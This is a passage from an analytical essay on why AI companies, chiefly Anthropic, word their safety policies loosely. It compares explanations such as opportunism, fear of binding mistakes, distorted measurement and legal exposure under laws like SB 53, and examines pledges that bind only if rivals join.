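Removing one consequence may only shift the distortion to a different judgment. GovAI points out that if Anthropic had kept its pause pledge and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the total risk. Under the new policy, calling a model "highly capable" can still lead to a delay or an outside review, so Anthropic has a reason to hold off on using that label. A company can also accept the label and dispute what follows from it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

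### Penalties for a company's own words

Companies may also choose vague wording because they can be fined under laws such as California's SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks. Even an honest company with 50 precise duties in its framework, and a 2 percent chance of accidentally failing each one in a given year, should expect about one breach a year. That breach might be no worse than when Anthropic once finished safety tests three days late. A lawyer would therefore advise replacing "within 90 days" with "regularly".

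If this explanation is right, firms should use vague language in documents the law covers and more specific language elsewhere. Anthropic fits this pattern fairly well, because the separate framework it wrote for legal compliance contains no binding safeguards.

However, legal exposure better explains where Anthropic put its promises than why it weakened them, and it is a poor explanation for the decision to drop the pause pledge. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, says staff could see discussion of something like version 3 as early as January 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect. The fines are also tiny compared with the cost of a pause.

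### Pledges that bind only if rivals join

A company that fears losing ground to its rivals could promise to hold back if they do too. An honest company gives up little by making this pledge, because it never has to stop alone. How much others can learn about the company from the pledge depends on whether its rivals might accept.

Suppose companies can offer to withhold dangerous models if their rivals do the same. If the whole industry withheld them, an honest company would gain 8 and an opportunist would lose 12 in profits. Either would gain 3 in goodwill just by making the offer. The honest company should always make it, but the opportunist should do so only if it sees less than a 25 percent chance that its rivals will accept, because at 25 percent its expected loss (12 × 0.25) equals the 3 it gains in goodwill. Observers therefore learn little about a company's motives from the offer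 while agreement looks unlikely, and much more once agreement is close.

To make acceptance easier, a serious offer would name the rivals, the evidence they would have to provide and a date. The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) isn't that specific, so a rival that wanted Anthropic's promises to take effect would have to guess what proof Anthropic would accept. Karnofsky says this part of version 3 was meant more to signal intentions than to solve the coordination problem. He opposed a stricter version because Anthropic can't see enough of what its competitors are doing and might have to stop when nobody thought stopping was useful.

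Conditions that involve every rival are also hard to meet. Kaplan said Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were "transparently doing the right thing" about catastrophic risk. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only about 33 percent. Thezvi objects that Kaplan's position amounts to being as responsible as the least responsible major rival, though he expects Anthropic to do better than that in practice.

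GovAI explains that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about rivals is too poor to show whether these conditions are met, the old policy would have required strong safeguards, but the new one doesn't.

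Firms have matched each other on a less demanding promise, with OpenAI following Anthropic in agreeing to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic made that promise without waiting for its rivals, but most of its promises to delay models still depend on them. An honest company worried about competition would treat the two kinds of promise differently, but so would an opportunist that was happy to host evaluators and didn't want to lose sales.

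### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares the four explanations with what AI developers, mainly Anthropic, have done.

| Explanation | Where it predicts loose wording | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunism | Wherever keeping the promise could cost a lot | Anthropic let people think its old pledge was firmer than it was | It promised to keep its chemical and biological protections whatever rivals do |
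| Fear of being bound to a mistake | Where the science is unsettled or rivals could benefit | Anthropic has firm dates for reports but vague conditions for delays | It has left out some cheap promises that would limit its freedom |
| Distorted measurement | Wherever a finding triggers an expensive duty | Anthropic declared a threshold met once this no longer stopped anything | It turned on stronger protections in 2025 under the old policy |
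| Legal exposure | In documents that a law enforces | Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance documents | Anthropic was discussing looser rules before SB 53 took effect |

Anthropic's precise deadlines for Risk Reports don't help much in choosing between the first two explanations. An honest company will accept a deadline because publishing a report doesn't depend on unsettled science, and an opportunistic one will accept it because a report doesn't stop a release. xAI's limit on lying was also precise, but the company released a model that exceeded it.

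Better evidence would come from promises that constrain an opportunist much more than an honest company. GovAI suggests two that Anthropic could have made when it introduced version 3: guaranteeing a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, and requiring the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability level. A waiting period for revisions would be a stronger test. If a looser policy took effect only 60 days after publication, an honest company that found a mistake in its rules would have to wait two months to fix it, but an opportunist could not loosen the rules in the week that its model failed a test. Anthropic still has no such waiting period, which counts against the idea that its only motive is fear of being bound to a mistake.

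The steps Anthropic has taken without promising them, such as the six-week delay in pretraining, reflect better on it. A company that feared rigid rules might well accept such a delay unilaterally while refusing to commit to it in advance. An opportunistic company would have less reason to accept one, apart from the delay's commercial benefits.

The two motives can also coexist in one company. Karnofsky and Thomas may sincerely want rules that reduce risk, while other managers value the same flexibility because it protects revenue. Both groups would support the same text, but they would disagree about a waiting period or about letting an outsider decide when a threshold had been crossed.

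Some loose wording may not be strategic. Thomas says the early versions of Anthropic's policy had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through", and that no secret internal version explained what a "commitment" really meant. People wrote the policy quickly, for a kind of risk nobody had managed before, and interpreted it as they went along. This plausibly explains the ambiguities in the first version, from 2023, but is less convincing for those that remain after several revisions, particularly once critics have pointed them out.

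New York's RAISE Act will provide another test when it takes effect in January 2027. If legal exposure is an important motive for vague wording, companies will likely make their compliance documents vaguer around that date and leave their voluntary policies mostly unchanged. If they loosen both, the law is probably not the main reason.
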